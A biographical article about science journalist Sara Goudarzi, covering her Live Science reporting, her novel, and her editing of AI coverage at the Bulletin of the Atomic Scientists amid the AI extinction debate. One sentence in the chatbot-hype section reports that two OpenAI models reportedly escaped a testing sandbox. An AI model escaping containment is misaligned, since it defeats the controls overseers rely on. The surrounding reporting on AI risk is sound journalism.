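# Sara Goudarzi: science journalist and editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

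## Education, science reporting and books before the Bulletin

Sara Goudarzi is a science journalist and novelist. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' page *Sara Goudarzi*, she is an associate editor there. The Bulletin is a nonprofit magazine and website covering man-made threats to humanity. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945. Goudarzi's earlier work was mostly science reporting for general readers. She has also taught writing and published a novel and several children's books.

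Goudarzi has an M.A. from New York University's Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute and an M.S. from Rutgers University, according to her Live Science author page, *Sara Goudarzi*. The page does not give a subject for the Rutgers degree. In *The Almond in the Apricot*, a podcast interview about Goudarzi's novel of the same name, the novelist G.P. Gottlieb says it was engineering. Goudarzi's published biographies do not give the branch of engineering or the year of either degree.

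### Reporting for Live Science

Her early reporting appeared mainly in Live Science, a science news website. Its archive holds at least 134 articles under her name, the oldest from November 2005. She wrote for the site until at least March 2007, averaging close to two articles a week. Her byline in April 2006 was "LiveScience Staff Writer", so she was on staff for part of this period.

Most of the articles report a single new study, on subjects as varied as fish that hold their breath for months, old ship logs that record the Earth's magnetic field, and a 248-dimensional object that mathematicians had mapped. Climate is the most regular subject. Of the 24 articles that Live Science lists around October 2006, seven are labeled "climate change", including reports on shrinking Alaskan lakes and a collapsed Antarctic ice shelf. Earlier that year she also covered a projected loss of plant and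 animal species and a mutation that might help avian flu spread to people. She wrote little about technology, with two articles on robots and one on a link between a brain and a computer.

The oldest article in the archive, Live Science's *Sign Language Improves Mental Abilities*, shows how she worked when she had room for more than one source. Michele Cooke, a geologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had noticed that students who knew American Sign Language were quicker than others at structural geology, which requires picturing how motionless rock once bent, broke and folded. Cooke and colleagues took a short course to six high schools for the deaf. About 80 pupils learned the terms and built sandboxes that imitate fault systems, and 20 of them later travelled to Utah to see real faults. The pupils quickly picked up material that Cooke's graduate students found hard.

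Goudarzi quoted Cooke's admission that the evidence was "only anecdotal" and consulted a second researcher, Marc Marschark of the Rochester Institute of Technology. Marschark said that native signers, deaf or hearing, outperform non-signers at mentally rotating shapes, but he was much less certain that people who learn to sign later would gain the same advantage. Cooke's attempts to get her college students to gesture in class had been inconclusive. The headline makes a stronger claim than the article, which describes no comparison group and ends with Marschark's doubts.

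Live Science's *The Future of Science*, also from the early months, is a question-and-answer interview with Alan Lightman, the physicist who wrote the novel *Einstein's Dreams*. Goudarzi suggested that pushing past a scientific boundary is often an art in itself. Lightman agreed that science and art both need creativity but wanted to keep them apart, because scientists look for truths about a physical world that exists without us, while artists look for emotional truths rooted in human life. When he named dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, as the discovery he most wanted to see, she pointed out that some scientists attribute the acceleration to a flaw in the theory of gravity instead.

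Lightman told Goudarzi that within a hundred years some organisms would be half human and half machine. When she asked whether scientists censor themselves, he said they did not, except in the early 1970s, when researchers held back from genetic engineering for fear of releasing new forms of life that could do great damage.

The robot articles are short news items from April 2006. *Robots Learn Navigation Trick from Ants* (Goudarzi, 2006) explains how a foraging ant finds its way home. The ant uses landmarks and also keeps a running estimate of its position, based on the distance it has walked and an internal compass. Biologists call this system a path integrator. It lets the ant head straight for the nest even after a winding outward trip, but small errors accumulate.

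Markus Knaden of the University of Zurich and colleagues moved some ants from a feeder to the nest and others elsewhere. The ants placed at the nest set off for the feeder again, while the rest returned to the nest first. According to Knaden, entering the nest and dropping the food crumb resets the ants' navigation system and clears the accumulated error. He told Goudarzi that autonomous robots already used findings from the ant experiments, and that adding a reset could make their navigation more reliable. The article names no such robot and reports no test of the idea on a machine, so only Knaden's statements support the headline's mention of robots.

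Ten days later, Goudarzi wrote about the Crusher, a 6.5-ton prototype of an unmanned military vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, in *Tough All-Terrain Military Robot Unveiled*. She described a frame of aluminium tubes and titanium joints over a steel plate that absorbs the shock of hitting rocks. Electric motors in the six wheels, powered by a hybrid turbo-diesel system, drive it at up to about 26 miles an hour, and it can carry more than 8,000 pounds of payload and armour. It steers itself over ditches and boulders. John Bares, the project's principal investigator, expected robots to be working beside troops within five to ten years.

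The article relies on the university's publicity. Two of Bares's remarks appear word for word in the announcement by Carnegie Mellon Today. In that announcement, Bares alone forecasts that such vehicles would serve first in support roles and later in tactical ones, but Goudarzi writes that "researchers predict" this. The article includes no comment from outside experts and doesn't discuss weapons or what could go wrong with a military vehicle that steers itself. It describes what the engineers had built clearly and specifically, and at this length there was probably not much space for anything else.

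Live Science's October 2006 article *Teenager Plays Video Game Just By Thinking* describes how a 14-year-old boy from St. Louis with epilepsy played the Atari game *Space Invaders* using his brain signals. Doctors had already implanted grids on his brain to monitor the condition, and researchers connected these to a computer running the game. They asked the boy to move his hands, talk and imagine things, and noted which signals went with which action. He then steered the game's cannon by moving his hand and tongue, and afterwards by only imagining those movements. Eric Leuthardt of Washington University in St. Louis said the boy cleared the first level almost at once and then mastered two levels of a harder, two-dimensional version.

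Leuthardt's group had done the same experiment with four adults and thought that the boy reacted faster and controlled the cannon more finely. Goudarzi added that one teenager is too few to tell. Her opening claim that the days of the joystick "could soon be over" is harder to defend, because the method needed hardware inside the skull that the boy had only because of his illness. A science fiction site reposted the story's opening from a Fox News version on 13 October 2006, under the title *Teen Plays ‘Space Invaders’ Using Only Brain Waves*.

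By March 2007 she was also writing longer explanatory pieces. For Live Science's *You Can't Travel Back in Time, Scientists Say*, she gathered the views of four physicists. Charles Liu compared space-time, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, to a sheet of spandex in which anything with mass makes a dimple; objects follow the curve of the dimple, and we experience that as gravity. Liu said we can retrace our path through space but can only move forward in time.

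Goudarzi then described two proposed ways around this. One is a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between two regions of space-time, in the same universe or different ones. Michio Kaku said that opening one would take the energy of a star, or else "negative energy", an exotic form with less energy than nothing. Brian Greene said that an extreme optimist might hope to adjust the wormhole's two mouths so that it joined two moments as well as two places, but that many specialists doubt this could work. The other proposal relies on cosmic strings, thin tubes of energy that may be left over from the early universe. J. Richard Gott thought that two parallel strings passing close to each other might bend space-time enough to allow travel into the past, though only a "super civilization" could attempt it.

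The four do not quite agree, and the headline reflects the view of Liu and Greene. Kaku and Gott see the obstacle as one of engineering and energy, and Kaku left the theoretical question to a future theory of everything. The article reports this disagreement fairly. It ends with the kind of time travel that physics permits, in which a traveller who flies near the speed of light ages a year while a million years pass on Earth.

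### Features and freelance work

Goudarzi later worked as a freelancer, according to The American Scholar's page *Sara Goudarzi*, which lists two of her articles. "Drone Zone", published on 29 February 2016, is about a project in Rwanda that its organisers hoped would change how people use drones, "for good" in the subtitle's words. She had written about another unmanned machine, the Crusher, ten years earlier. The second article, "Unstacking the Deck", was published on 5 June 2017.

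In 2022 she wrote three features on biology for the science magazine Nautilus, dated January, June and December on its page *Sara Goudarzi*. The June feature, "Unlocking Mom's Brain", presents maternal care as a way to study social instincts in general. The December feature, "Communication Breakdown in the Brain", covers research that aims to restore normal signalling between neurons.

Goudarzi's January 2022 Nautilus feature about crops, *Plants Fight for Their Lives*, opens in an imagined 2050. The world's population has reached 9.9 billion, up by 2.3 billion, and demand for food has risen by 70 to 100 percent, while farmland has shrunk and the weather has become more extreme. Farmers cope by planting more densely. Goudarzi then explains that they could not have done this three decades earlier because plants that stand too close together compete for water, minerals and other nutrients.

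A plant's roots, shoots and leaves exchange signals that help it adjust to its surroundings, and researchers hope to raise yields by altering the genes behind those signals, according to the caption on Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's copy, *Plants fight for their lives*. For the sake of the story, the opening describes this as already achieved. In the subtitle, the genetic change only "might secure the world's food supply".

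Her profile from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, *Sara Goudarzi*, also lists Scientific American, The New York Times, National Geographic News and BBC Future among her outlets. It describes her as a writer and editor but lists no articles she wrote for the society. Gottlieb adds The Christian Science Monitor, The Globe and Mail and Science World, a magazine from the children's publisher Scholastic. These biographical notes give no article titles or dates, so they reveal little about what she wrote for these outlets.

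While working as a journalist, Goudarzi also taught writing at New York University (NYU) and at Mediabistro, a training and jobs site for media professionals. She was already teaching at NYU when Live Science wrote its biographical note on her, which also mentions that she was working on her first novel, "in which literature is garnished with science".

### The novel and the other books

Deep Vellum, a nonprofit press in Dallas, published Goudarzi's novel *The Almond in the Apricot* in February 2022. Emma, a 29-year-old engineer who designs sewers in New Jersey, loses her closest friend, Spencer, in a road accident in Manhattan. She begins to have vivid dreams that form a continuous story, in which she is Lily, a seventh-grader in a bombed city called Touran in the 1980s. Convinced that the dreams lead somewhere real, she seeks out Kerr Jacobs, a physicist who looks strikingly like Spencer,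 and questions him about wormholes. When a bomb hits the neighbourhood of Nima, a boy Lily has befriended beside an apricot orchard, Emma wants to spare Lily the kind of loss she has suffered herself, and in the process she comes to accept Spencer's death.

The physics is much the same as in the 2007 time travel article. That article opens with the wish to hug a dead loved one again, and Emma first wants to go back to the night of the accident and keep Spencer company. In *Exploring Grief and Space-Time*, a long review for The Woven Tale Press, Lanie Tankard says Emma reads about time travel in the Rutgers library and asks her psychologist about the observer effect, the idea that observing an event alters its outcome. The psychologist does not accept that the dreams are wormholes. Kerr is no more encouraging and relies on research findings that wormholes would be weak and unstable, which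 is roughly the view Greene took in the article.

Reviewers interpreted the parallel universe differently. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Almond in the Apricot* (2021), treats it as the premise, something Emma has stumbled upon. Tankard considers several readings, including lucid dreaming, a past life and a mind under the pressure of guilt, without settling on one. She suggests that the name Touran, which can mean a gateway or arch, might hint at a wormhole. Touran is also the name of a biosphere reserve in Iran.

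Reviews of *The Almond in the Apricot* were favourable, with reservations. Publishers Weekly called the novel "exquisite and magical" and admired its concise remarks on grief, but found the ending rushed and unsatisfying, with many questions left open. The publisher's description on The Portobello Bookshop's website includes the praise but not the criticism. It also quotes Tessa Terry of Booklist, who considered the book at heart a story about two friendships, one ending and one beginning. Foreword Reviews called it an "affecting novel".

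Tankard liked the book more than Publishers Weekly did and was more specific about its faults. She thought the early prose had too many adjectives, citing a "small rectangular glossy white table", and that the story picks up only around the tenth chapter, once the minor characters are in place. She also noted that Kerr and Emma's boyfriend Peter drop out of the plot towards the end. She most valued the novel's attention to Emma's work. It explains how engineers blow smoke into manholes to find leaks in sewer lines, and Tankard knew of few books that look at such work. She closed with a line from Lightman's *Einstein's Dreams* about time as a circle, an idea she thought Goudarzi had portrayed well.

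NewSouth Books aimed *The Almond in the Apricot* partly at readers interested in refugee and immigrant lives, and its page for the novel mentions that Goudarzi grew up in Iran, Kenya and the United States. Poets & Writers has a recording of her reading from the book. She had already held a fellowship at the Writers in Paradise conference in 2017, and she is an alumna of Tin House, which runs workshops.

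Scholastic publishes her children's books. *Leila's Day at the Pool* came out in 2022, the same year as the novel. Some biographies list *Amazing Animals* as a single title, but Tankard describes it as a series to which Goudarzi contributed several books. She also writes poetry and translates. Aevitas Creative Management, the literary agency that represented the novel, mentions both, and Gottlieb's list of her outlets includes two literary magazines, The Adirondack Review and Drunken Boat. Her biographies don't name any of the poems or the language she translates from.

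## The move to the Bulletin and how AI became part of the job

Goudarzi was working for the Bulletin by the end of 2022. In a column on its website dated 29 December, Goudarzi (2022) picked out four of the year's articles on disruptive technologies, the Bulletin's term for new technologies that could cause large-scale harm. Since she was choosing from the year's articles as an editor, she had presumably been there for at least part of the year. Her biography on the Bulletin's site gives no start date, and no announcement of her appointment has been found. The latest of her three Nautilus features, also from December 2022, doesn't help date the move because she could have freelanced while working as an editor.

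The Bulletin did announce at least one other appointment from this period. Its notice *Susan D'Agostino joins the Bulletin* (2021), published that February, welcomed D'Agostino, a science writer with a doctorate in mathematics, as an associate editor. D'Agostino later left to report on technology and innovation for Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities. An undated notice of that move on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, names no successor, so it does not show whether Goudarzi took over any of D'Agostino's work.

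Goudarzi is an "associate editor" on the Bulletin's biography page and "disruptive technologies editor" in its newsletter of 13 April 2023. The two titles seem to describe one job, the first giving her rank and the second her subject. Another associate editor, Jessica McKenzie, joined in October 2021 to oversee climate coverage (Ahmed, 2021, *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor*). Goudarzi was still an associate editor in October 2026, according to her author page at People's World, a news site that carries one of her articles. That page's wording is almost identical to the Bulletin's biography, so it is probably a copy and adds little independent confirmation.

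### Editing a subject area

The Bulletin's editors divide its coverage by subject. In a post on Goudarzi's Bluesky profile, a colleague who covers climate refers potential contributors to Goudarzi for disruptive technologies, Matt Field for biosecurity and health, and François Diaz-Maurin for nuclear energy and weapons. In her own pinned post, Goudarzi invites "tips and pitches related to disruptive tech", so her job evidently includes considering other people's article ideas as well as writing.

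In *Introduction*, which opens a set of magazine articles, Goudarzi (2025) calls the printed magazine a disruptive technology, like the printing press and the internet. She writes that inventions have often improved human life, but that each carried a risk of undesirable effects far greater than its benefits. She names misinformation and AI as the two connected forces now reshaping society. Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has made new kinds of false information easier to spread on a large scale. People also use it in everyday life to plan meals and write college essays.

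Goudarzi turns to her contributors to assess the risks. Abi Olvera, an editorial fellow at the Bulletin, wants more diversified research into AI's risks and benefits because no one is certain how the technology might influence the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge finds nothing close to a consensus on what the next decade of AI will bring, and he regards that disagreement as a radical uncertainty about the global future. Goudarzi describes the dispute without taking a side. Some people, she writes, expect AI to reach human-level cognition soon, while others think that today's capabilities cannot be scaled up that far and that the hype draws attention away from harm already being done.

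The Bulletin's newsletter of 1 January 2026 promoted the articles by Olvera and Ó hÉigeartaigh along with several others. In one of the others, Jacob N. Shapiro and Vestal McIntyre argued that a society that cannot agree on the core facts of its history has no basis for holding politicians responsible. In another, the former editorial fellow Trenton W. Ford traced division on social media to the structure of the platforms, including their algorithms and metrics. The newsletter does not credit an editor for each article, so Goudarzi's part in each is unknown.

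Before the 2024 US presidential election, Goudarzi, Field, McKenzie, Diaz-Maurin and Thomas Gaulkin, a multimedia editor, produced an interactive timeline of how the Trump and Biden administrations had handled the threats the Bulletin covers. According to the Bulletin's newsletter of 2 January 2025, the editorial team selected key moments in nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and disruptive technologies, and the multimedia team arranged them so that readers could compare the two presidencies.

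### AI's growing share of the desk

AI was within the Bulletin's remit before Goudarzi arrived. The Bulletin's founders had been concerned with more than nuclear weapons from the start. Mecklin (2018), then editor-in-chief, quoted founding co-editor Eugene Rabinowitch, who considered the problems raised by the bomb "but one aspect" of a broader and more complex challenge.

In 2020, E. Tammy Kim profiled the Bulletin for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Mecklin told Kim that the magazine was then about 40 percent focused on nuclear matters and 40 percent on climate, which left roughly a fifth for everything else. He described the third area, disruptive technologies, as a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes the other two dangers worse. Kim's article already mentioned AI as part of that area, as Jon Allsop and Mike Laws recalled in *Q&A* (2023), a CJR interview with Mecklin.

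The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts biotechnology among the disruptive technologies, but biosecurity has its own tab on the website and its own editor, Field. That leaves Goudarzi mainly with digital technology: AI, surveillance, misinformation and the companies behind them.

AI's share of this work grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both articles listed under disruptive technologies in the Bulletin's April 2023 newsletter are about AI. Goudarzi wrote one of them, arguing that the news industry's response to generative AI would separate legitimate media organisations from the rest. In the other, Robert Oppenheimer's grandson argued that countries should expand scientific collaboration and avoid secrecy to prevent an AI arms race, and that they should have done the same with nuclear technology.

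In June, Laws asked Mecklin about an article by Goudarzi on the dangers of AI and described the desk's output as "largely centering on" the technology. That was an outsider's impression rather than a count of articles, and two items in one newsletter are a very small sample. Goudarzi's year-end columns cover a longer period.

### The year-in-review columns

Only one of the four selections in the column for 2022 dealt directly with AI. In that three-part package, "Will AI destroy art? Or just change it?", experts from artistic and technical fields wrote about the ethics, economics and artistic value of machine-made images.

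A second selection covered the surveillance that women seeking abortions could face without *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. It drew on a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group in New York, and first appeared before the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. The other two were about misinformation. In one, Alan C. Miller, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, examined why people are susceptible to conspiracy theories, such as the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. The other described how Russia and China used social media influencers, spam services and partnerships with media organisations to blame the United States for the war in Ukraine, and discussed whether such propaganda changes opinions or only exposes existing biases.

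Goudarzi's opening paragraph gives AI more prominence than her selections do. She names three harms that people were already experiencing: the spread of false information, AI programs' unauthorised use of art, and AI surveillance that governments might use to track and help prosecute women who seek abortions. The column does not mention ChatGPT, which was then a month old.

A year later AI was the main subject. It had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" on the site in 2023, according to the summary of Goudarzi's column in the Bulletin's newsletter of 1 January 2024. Authors and editors had tried to explain how AI applications work and to examine their risks and possibilities. The summary does not list the articles she chose. Field's selection of the year's biosecurity coverage also included AI's potential to help bioterrorists.

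It is unclear whether Goudarzi wrote a column for 2024. For her 2025 column, "How Big Tech redefined governance and the economy in 2025", she chose articles on the AI revolution and the growing influence of technology companies. The newsletter again did not list her selections. The columns for 2022, 2023 and 2025 came out in the last days of December or on New Year's Day, so one for 2026 would not be due until the end of the year.

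In her 2022 column, Goudarzi presented AI as one of several tools that people could misuse. Her 2023 column was about understanding the technology itself, and by 2025 she was writing about the companies that build it and their integration with government.

This emphasis on harm already under way is not an obvious fit for a magazine devoted to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse of civilisation. In 2022 Mecklin told Covering Climate Now, a climate journalism initiative, that if people neglect the existential issues, "there won't be a civilization" in which other issues can play out. Disputes over AI art do not threaten civilisation, but covering misinformation and surveillance is easier to justify on Mecklin's terms if they weaken a society's ability to deal with nuclear weapons or climate change, which is roughly what "threat multiplier" implies.

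### Editorial fellows

The Bulletin also brings in outside writers as editorial fellows. On 5 August 2026, Mecklin (2026) invited applications in two subject areas, biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI", in *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*. Olvera's magazine article on the need for better frameworks to guide decisions about AI gives an idea of what a fellow in this field might write. Olvera argued that leaders' present choices about AI governance and research priorities could set a course for generations, and that researchers from many fields needed to work together before those choices became difficult to change.

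The editor-in-chief chooses the fellows in consultation with the chief executive and the editorial staff, so Goudarzi may be consulted but does not make the final choice. That same month, the Bulletin announced Sharon Weinberger as its new editor-in-chief. It planned to name the fellows in September.

### AI and the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin is best known to the public for the Doomsday Clock, which it created in 1947. The Clock is a yearly symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. The Science and Security Board sets the time in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026).

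The magazine's subject editors have no stated role in that decision, although Mecklin edited the 2026 statement. Members of the Science and Security Board, however, also serve as the Bulletin's editorial advisory board (Starkey, 2024).

In 2023, Laws asked Mecklin whether the board considered AI on its own when setting the Clock, or only its links to nuclear weapons. Mecklin replied that the board discussed how threats intersect, including through automation in weapons and the command systems that control them. Board members had also discussed artificial general intelligence, which Mecklin described as a machine superintelligence that might threaten humanity's existence. Experts disagreed about whether or when it would arrive. He did not say how much weight the board gave to either danger. The Clock had moved to 90 seconds to midnight that January, largely because of the war in Ukraine.

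On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. It begins its discussion of disruptive technologies with AI, noting that investment is growing rapidly and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are used in critical processes even though they tend to "hallucinate", or produce false statements. The board says AI has made predictions of the structure of proteins and other biological molecules more accurate, but that some researchers fear people will use it to design new pathogens.

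The board regards the military's use of AI for logistics and planning as relatively benign. It is more concerned about AI in command and control, especially of nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, had said that a human would always make the final decision to use such weapons, but that AI might conceivably be part of the systems that support the decision. The board objects that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard if that person depends too heavily on a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

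The board also criticises governments for putting innovation ahead of safety. The Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI safety, and the European Union was under pressure from Washington and industry lobbyists to delay or weaken parts of its AI Act.

The board gives the most space to misinformation, warning that AI can speed up the corruption of public information and so hinder efforts to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This is the threat multiplier argument in detail, and it links AI with false information much as Goudarzi had in the magazine a month earlier. The board's examples include Russian and Chinese deepfakes (fabricated but realistic videos) and AI-generated videos shared by Trump that promoted a medical conspiracy theory. The board calls for appropriate governance of AI and social media platforms, but notes that many platforms are retreating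 from their commitments to moderate content.

The board does not mention superintelligence in this part of the statement. After AI, it discusses cuts in American research funding, the growing risk of conflict in space, and Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. It expects Golden Dome to provide little protection and to deepen an arms race.

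## Articles on AI, from the 2023 extinction statement to October 2026

Several of Goudarzi's signed articles on AI cover the dispute between people who warn that AI could destroy humanity and those who reply that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. The headline of the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, describing the risk itself as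 "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the statement compares only the priority that each danger deserves.

Goudarzi (2023) covered the statement for the Bulletin the same day in a short article. She quotes the statement, reports that more than 350 people signed it, and mentions a March open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had asked AI labs to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. She then divides the concerns about language and image models into two groups. The "obvious effects" include misinformation, bias, plagiarism, copyright problems and influence on politics. The others are "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities", such as systems that develop human-like abilities and use them to do harm.

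Goudarzi observes that the people who raise the second kind of concern are often those building the technology, and asks why they release it and keep improving it if they are so afraid of it. She writes that AI is not a tsunami, and that if it is causing existential worry, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on". As another explanation, she suggests that the loudest people may not be the ones describing the technology's current abilities most clearly.

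The first idea takes the fear at face value and is close to the March letter's request for a pause, while the second casts doubt on the people who express the fear. Goudarzi does not choose between them. One reader asked in the comments how anyone could slow AI research when so many countries were doing it, a difficulty the article does not discuss.

Goudarzi quotes only one person on the statement, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. In a tweet, Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from their own data theft, heavy energy use, spread of bias and pollution of public information. Bender wrote that the right response was to pull off the mask, as in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*.

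Goudarzi quotes no signatory explaining the fear of extinction. This makes the article one-sided, because not all the signatories had a product to sell. She introduces them as "industry professionals", but the Center for AI Safety also lists philosophers, legal scholars, economists and pandemic scientists, and Goudarzi identifies Hinton as an emeritus professor. Bender's accusation fits Altman and Hassabis much better than the signatories outside the industry.

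The article ends by assessing large language models. Goudarzi writes that they "aren't very good at innovating" and that they often make errors because they predict text from patterns, without understanding or knowledge. Prediction helps explain the errors, since a likely sentence can still be false, but it is weaker support for her point about innovation, for which she gives no examples. She wrote this in May 2023, and AI has since contributed to original research. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) counts an OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, among the year's breakthroughs.

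The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also indexes an article by Goudarzi under Altman's name. It may well be this one, since she names him first among the signatories.

### The exchange with Columbia Journalism Review

A week later, Mike Laws of CJR told John Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, that Goudarzi had "sounded somewhat skeptical" about the statement, and asked what he and the newsroom thought. Mecklin disagreed with that description. He said the article "simply said the statement had been issued" and mentioned that people held different views of AI's dangers. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible harms seriously and start regulating.

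Laws then pointed out that Goudarzi had criticised the makers of AI for raising the alarm about their own work, and asked whether the Bulletin's founders, who came from the Manhattan Project, had done anything different. Mecklin replied that the article "merely noted" that AI was already causing significant problems, and that some observers wondered whether the warnings were meant to distract from efforts to regulate them. He saw no contradiction, saying that the Bulletin's staff and contributors had always offered conflicting views. He cited "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", a recent Newsweek article that the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written.

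The article is closer to CJR's reading. Mecklin is right that it reports the statement and lists existing harms, and that the accusation of deliberate distraction comes from someone else. But his "observers" are one person, Bender, who complained about distraction from the companies' practices and didn't mention regulation. Goudarzi doesn't attribute the remark about the loudest voices or the label "science fictionish" to anyone. She is mostly sceptical of the people giving the warning, and never says that AI could not cause extinction.

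Mecklin could have answered Laws's comparison by pointing out that the Bulletin's founders, whom CJR calls "conscience-stricken alumni" of the Manhattan Project, had left the work they were warning about. Goudarzi had asked why people continue to develop a technology they say they fear.

The Bulletin continued to debate the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Before the 2024 presidential election, it published "AI and the A-bomb: What the analogy captures and misses", by Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero.

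### From chatbots to the Trump administration

Goudarzi returned to the subject that September in *Popping the chatbot hype balloon* (2023), a six-page article in the Bulletin's magazine. In the abstract, Goudarzi again separates "concrete and tangible" concerns from existential ones. The concrete concerns now include the harvesting of personal data, along with bias and misinformation. The existential fear is that chatbots will lead to machines with human-like cognitive abilities.

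In the magazine article, Goudarzi proposes that readers judge these fears by looking at how chatbots work and at the human labour and data that go into them. Companies train chatbots on enormous amounts of text that people wrote, and pay workers to rate or correct the answers, so a reply that seems to come from an independent mind depends on a great deal of human effort. This is a good way to test claims about what a chatbot already is, but it is less useful for predicting what later systems will be able to do, which is what the existential fears are about.

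The abstract, from September 2023, concludes that chatbots are innovative but "hardly the stuff of science fiction". By July 2026, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software (Fortune, 2026).

Goudarzi also spoke on Media Masters, Paul Blanchard's podcast of interviews with people in the media, about the threat that chatbots pose to journalism by scraping, or automatically copying, information from other sources. This is one of the present harms of AI. The episode is undated, so it is unclear whether it came before or after she wrote about the news industry's response to generative AI in April 2023.

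Some of her work for the desk has little to do with AI. One interview is about H.R. 9495, a bill the US House of Representatives passed in November 2024. It would have let the Treasury Department revoke the tax-exempt status of any nonprofit it decided was supporting terrorism. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that nonprofits feared a government could use this power to silence activists. The bill still needed approval from the Democratic-controlled Senate and was unlikely to become law that year, although the next Congress could try again.

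The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists files the interview under disruptive technologies, even though the bill is about nonprofits' taxes. The desk evidently defines its subject broadly. The bill was also directly relevant to the Bulletin, which is a tax-exempt nonprofit.

Around the same time, Goudarzi wrote "Trump's potential impact on emerging and disruptive technologies". Outside writers then contributed a series of memos addressed to Trump on the same subject. Walter Scheirer asked for AI policies that focus on "real—not speculative—concerns", close to the distinction Goudarzi had drawn in 2023. Johnathan Falcone wanted specific guidelines for AI in nuclear command and control. Goudarzi and her colleague Thomas Gaulkin also co-wrote an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *language models* page lists under both AI and the Doomsday Clock.

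Goudarzi is more detached in her December 2025 magazine introduction, where she reports the dispute over AI hype without taking a side. She notes that companies were using AI to automate tasks and that people were increasingly using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, in their personal lives. In 2023 she had described language models mainly as predictors of text. It is hard to tell whether her opinion had changed, because an introduction to other people's articles leaves less room for the editor's own views than a short piece on the day's news.

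### Coxon's resignation and the October 2026 article

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI can do. He accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

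Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Others had given similar warnings. Fortune counted at least five notable departures or group statements over safety at the leading labs since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of such labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

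Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, thinks Coxon's post spread so far because events earlier in the year had convinced more people outside the industry that AI might affect them. These events included the Navier-Stokes result and an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. In his view, frightening stories were then the easiest to pass on. The post's reach is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

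On 8 October, a month after the resignation, People's World published an article under Goudarzi's name in its environment section, "How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business". According to its summary line, Coxon's resignation had drawn a lot of attention to the safety of AI companies' research. Goudarzi's author page on the site dates from the same day and lists nothing else by her, which is consistent with either a reprint or a single commission. No Bulletin version is known under that title. It is unclear whether the article is an essay or an interview, so the words "bad science" might be Goudarzi's, an interviewee's or a headline writer's.

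### Do extinction warnings serve business?

Other writers were making a similar argument that autumn. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, Richard Seymour claims that when AI insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He adds, much as Bender had in 2023, that the "extinction fantasy" distracts from damage AI is already doing. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the warnings can double as advertising for the technology's extraordinary power, which could be true even if the insiders are sincere.

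The strongest reply came on 15 October from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers unnamed "cynical commentators" and does not direct the reply at Goudarzi. He distinguishes three theories of why companies would talk about extinction:

- The talk is hype, because a system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a customer's business.
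- It is a distraction from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use.
- It is an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation in their own favour. If AI is that dangerous, the government might trust only a few large companies with it and ban their competitors.

Alexander considers all three "clearly false". He argues first that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. These figures do not prove that the danger is real, but they make it hard to argue that companies invented the fear to sell products.

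His second argument is that the executives who now warn about extinction were already doing so before they had AI companies to promote, and many started before they entered the industry. This timing is good evidence that they are sincere, although a sincere belief can later become useful to a business.

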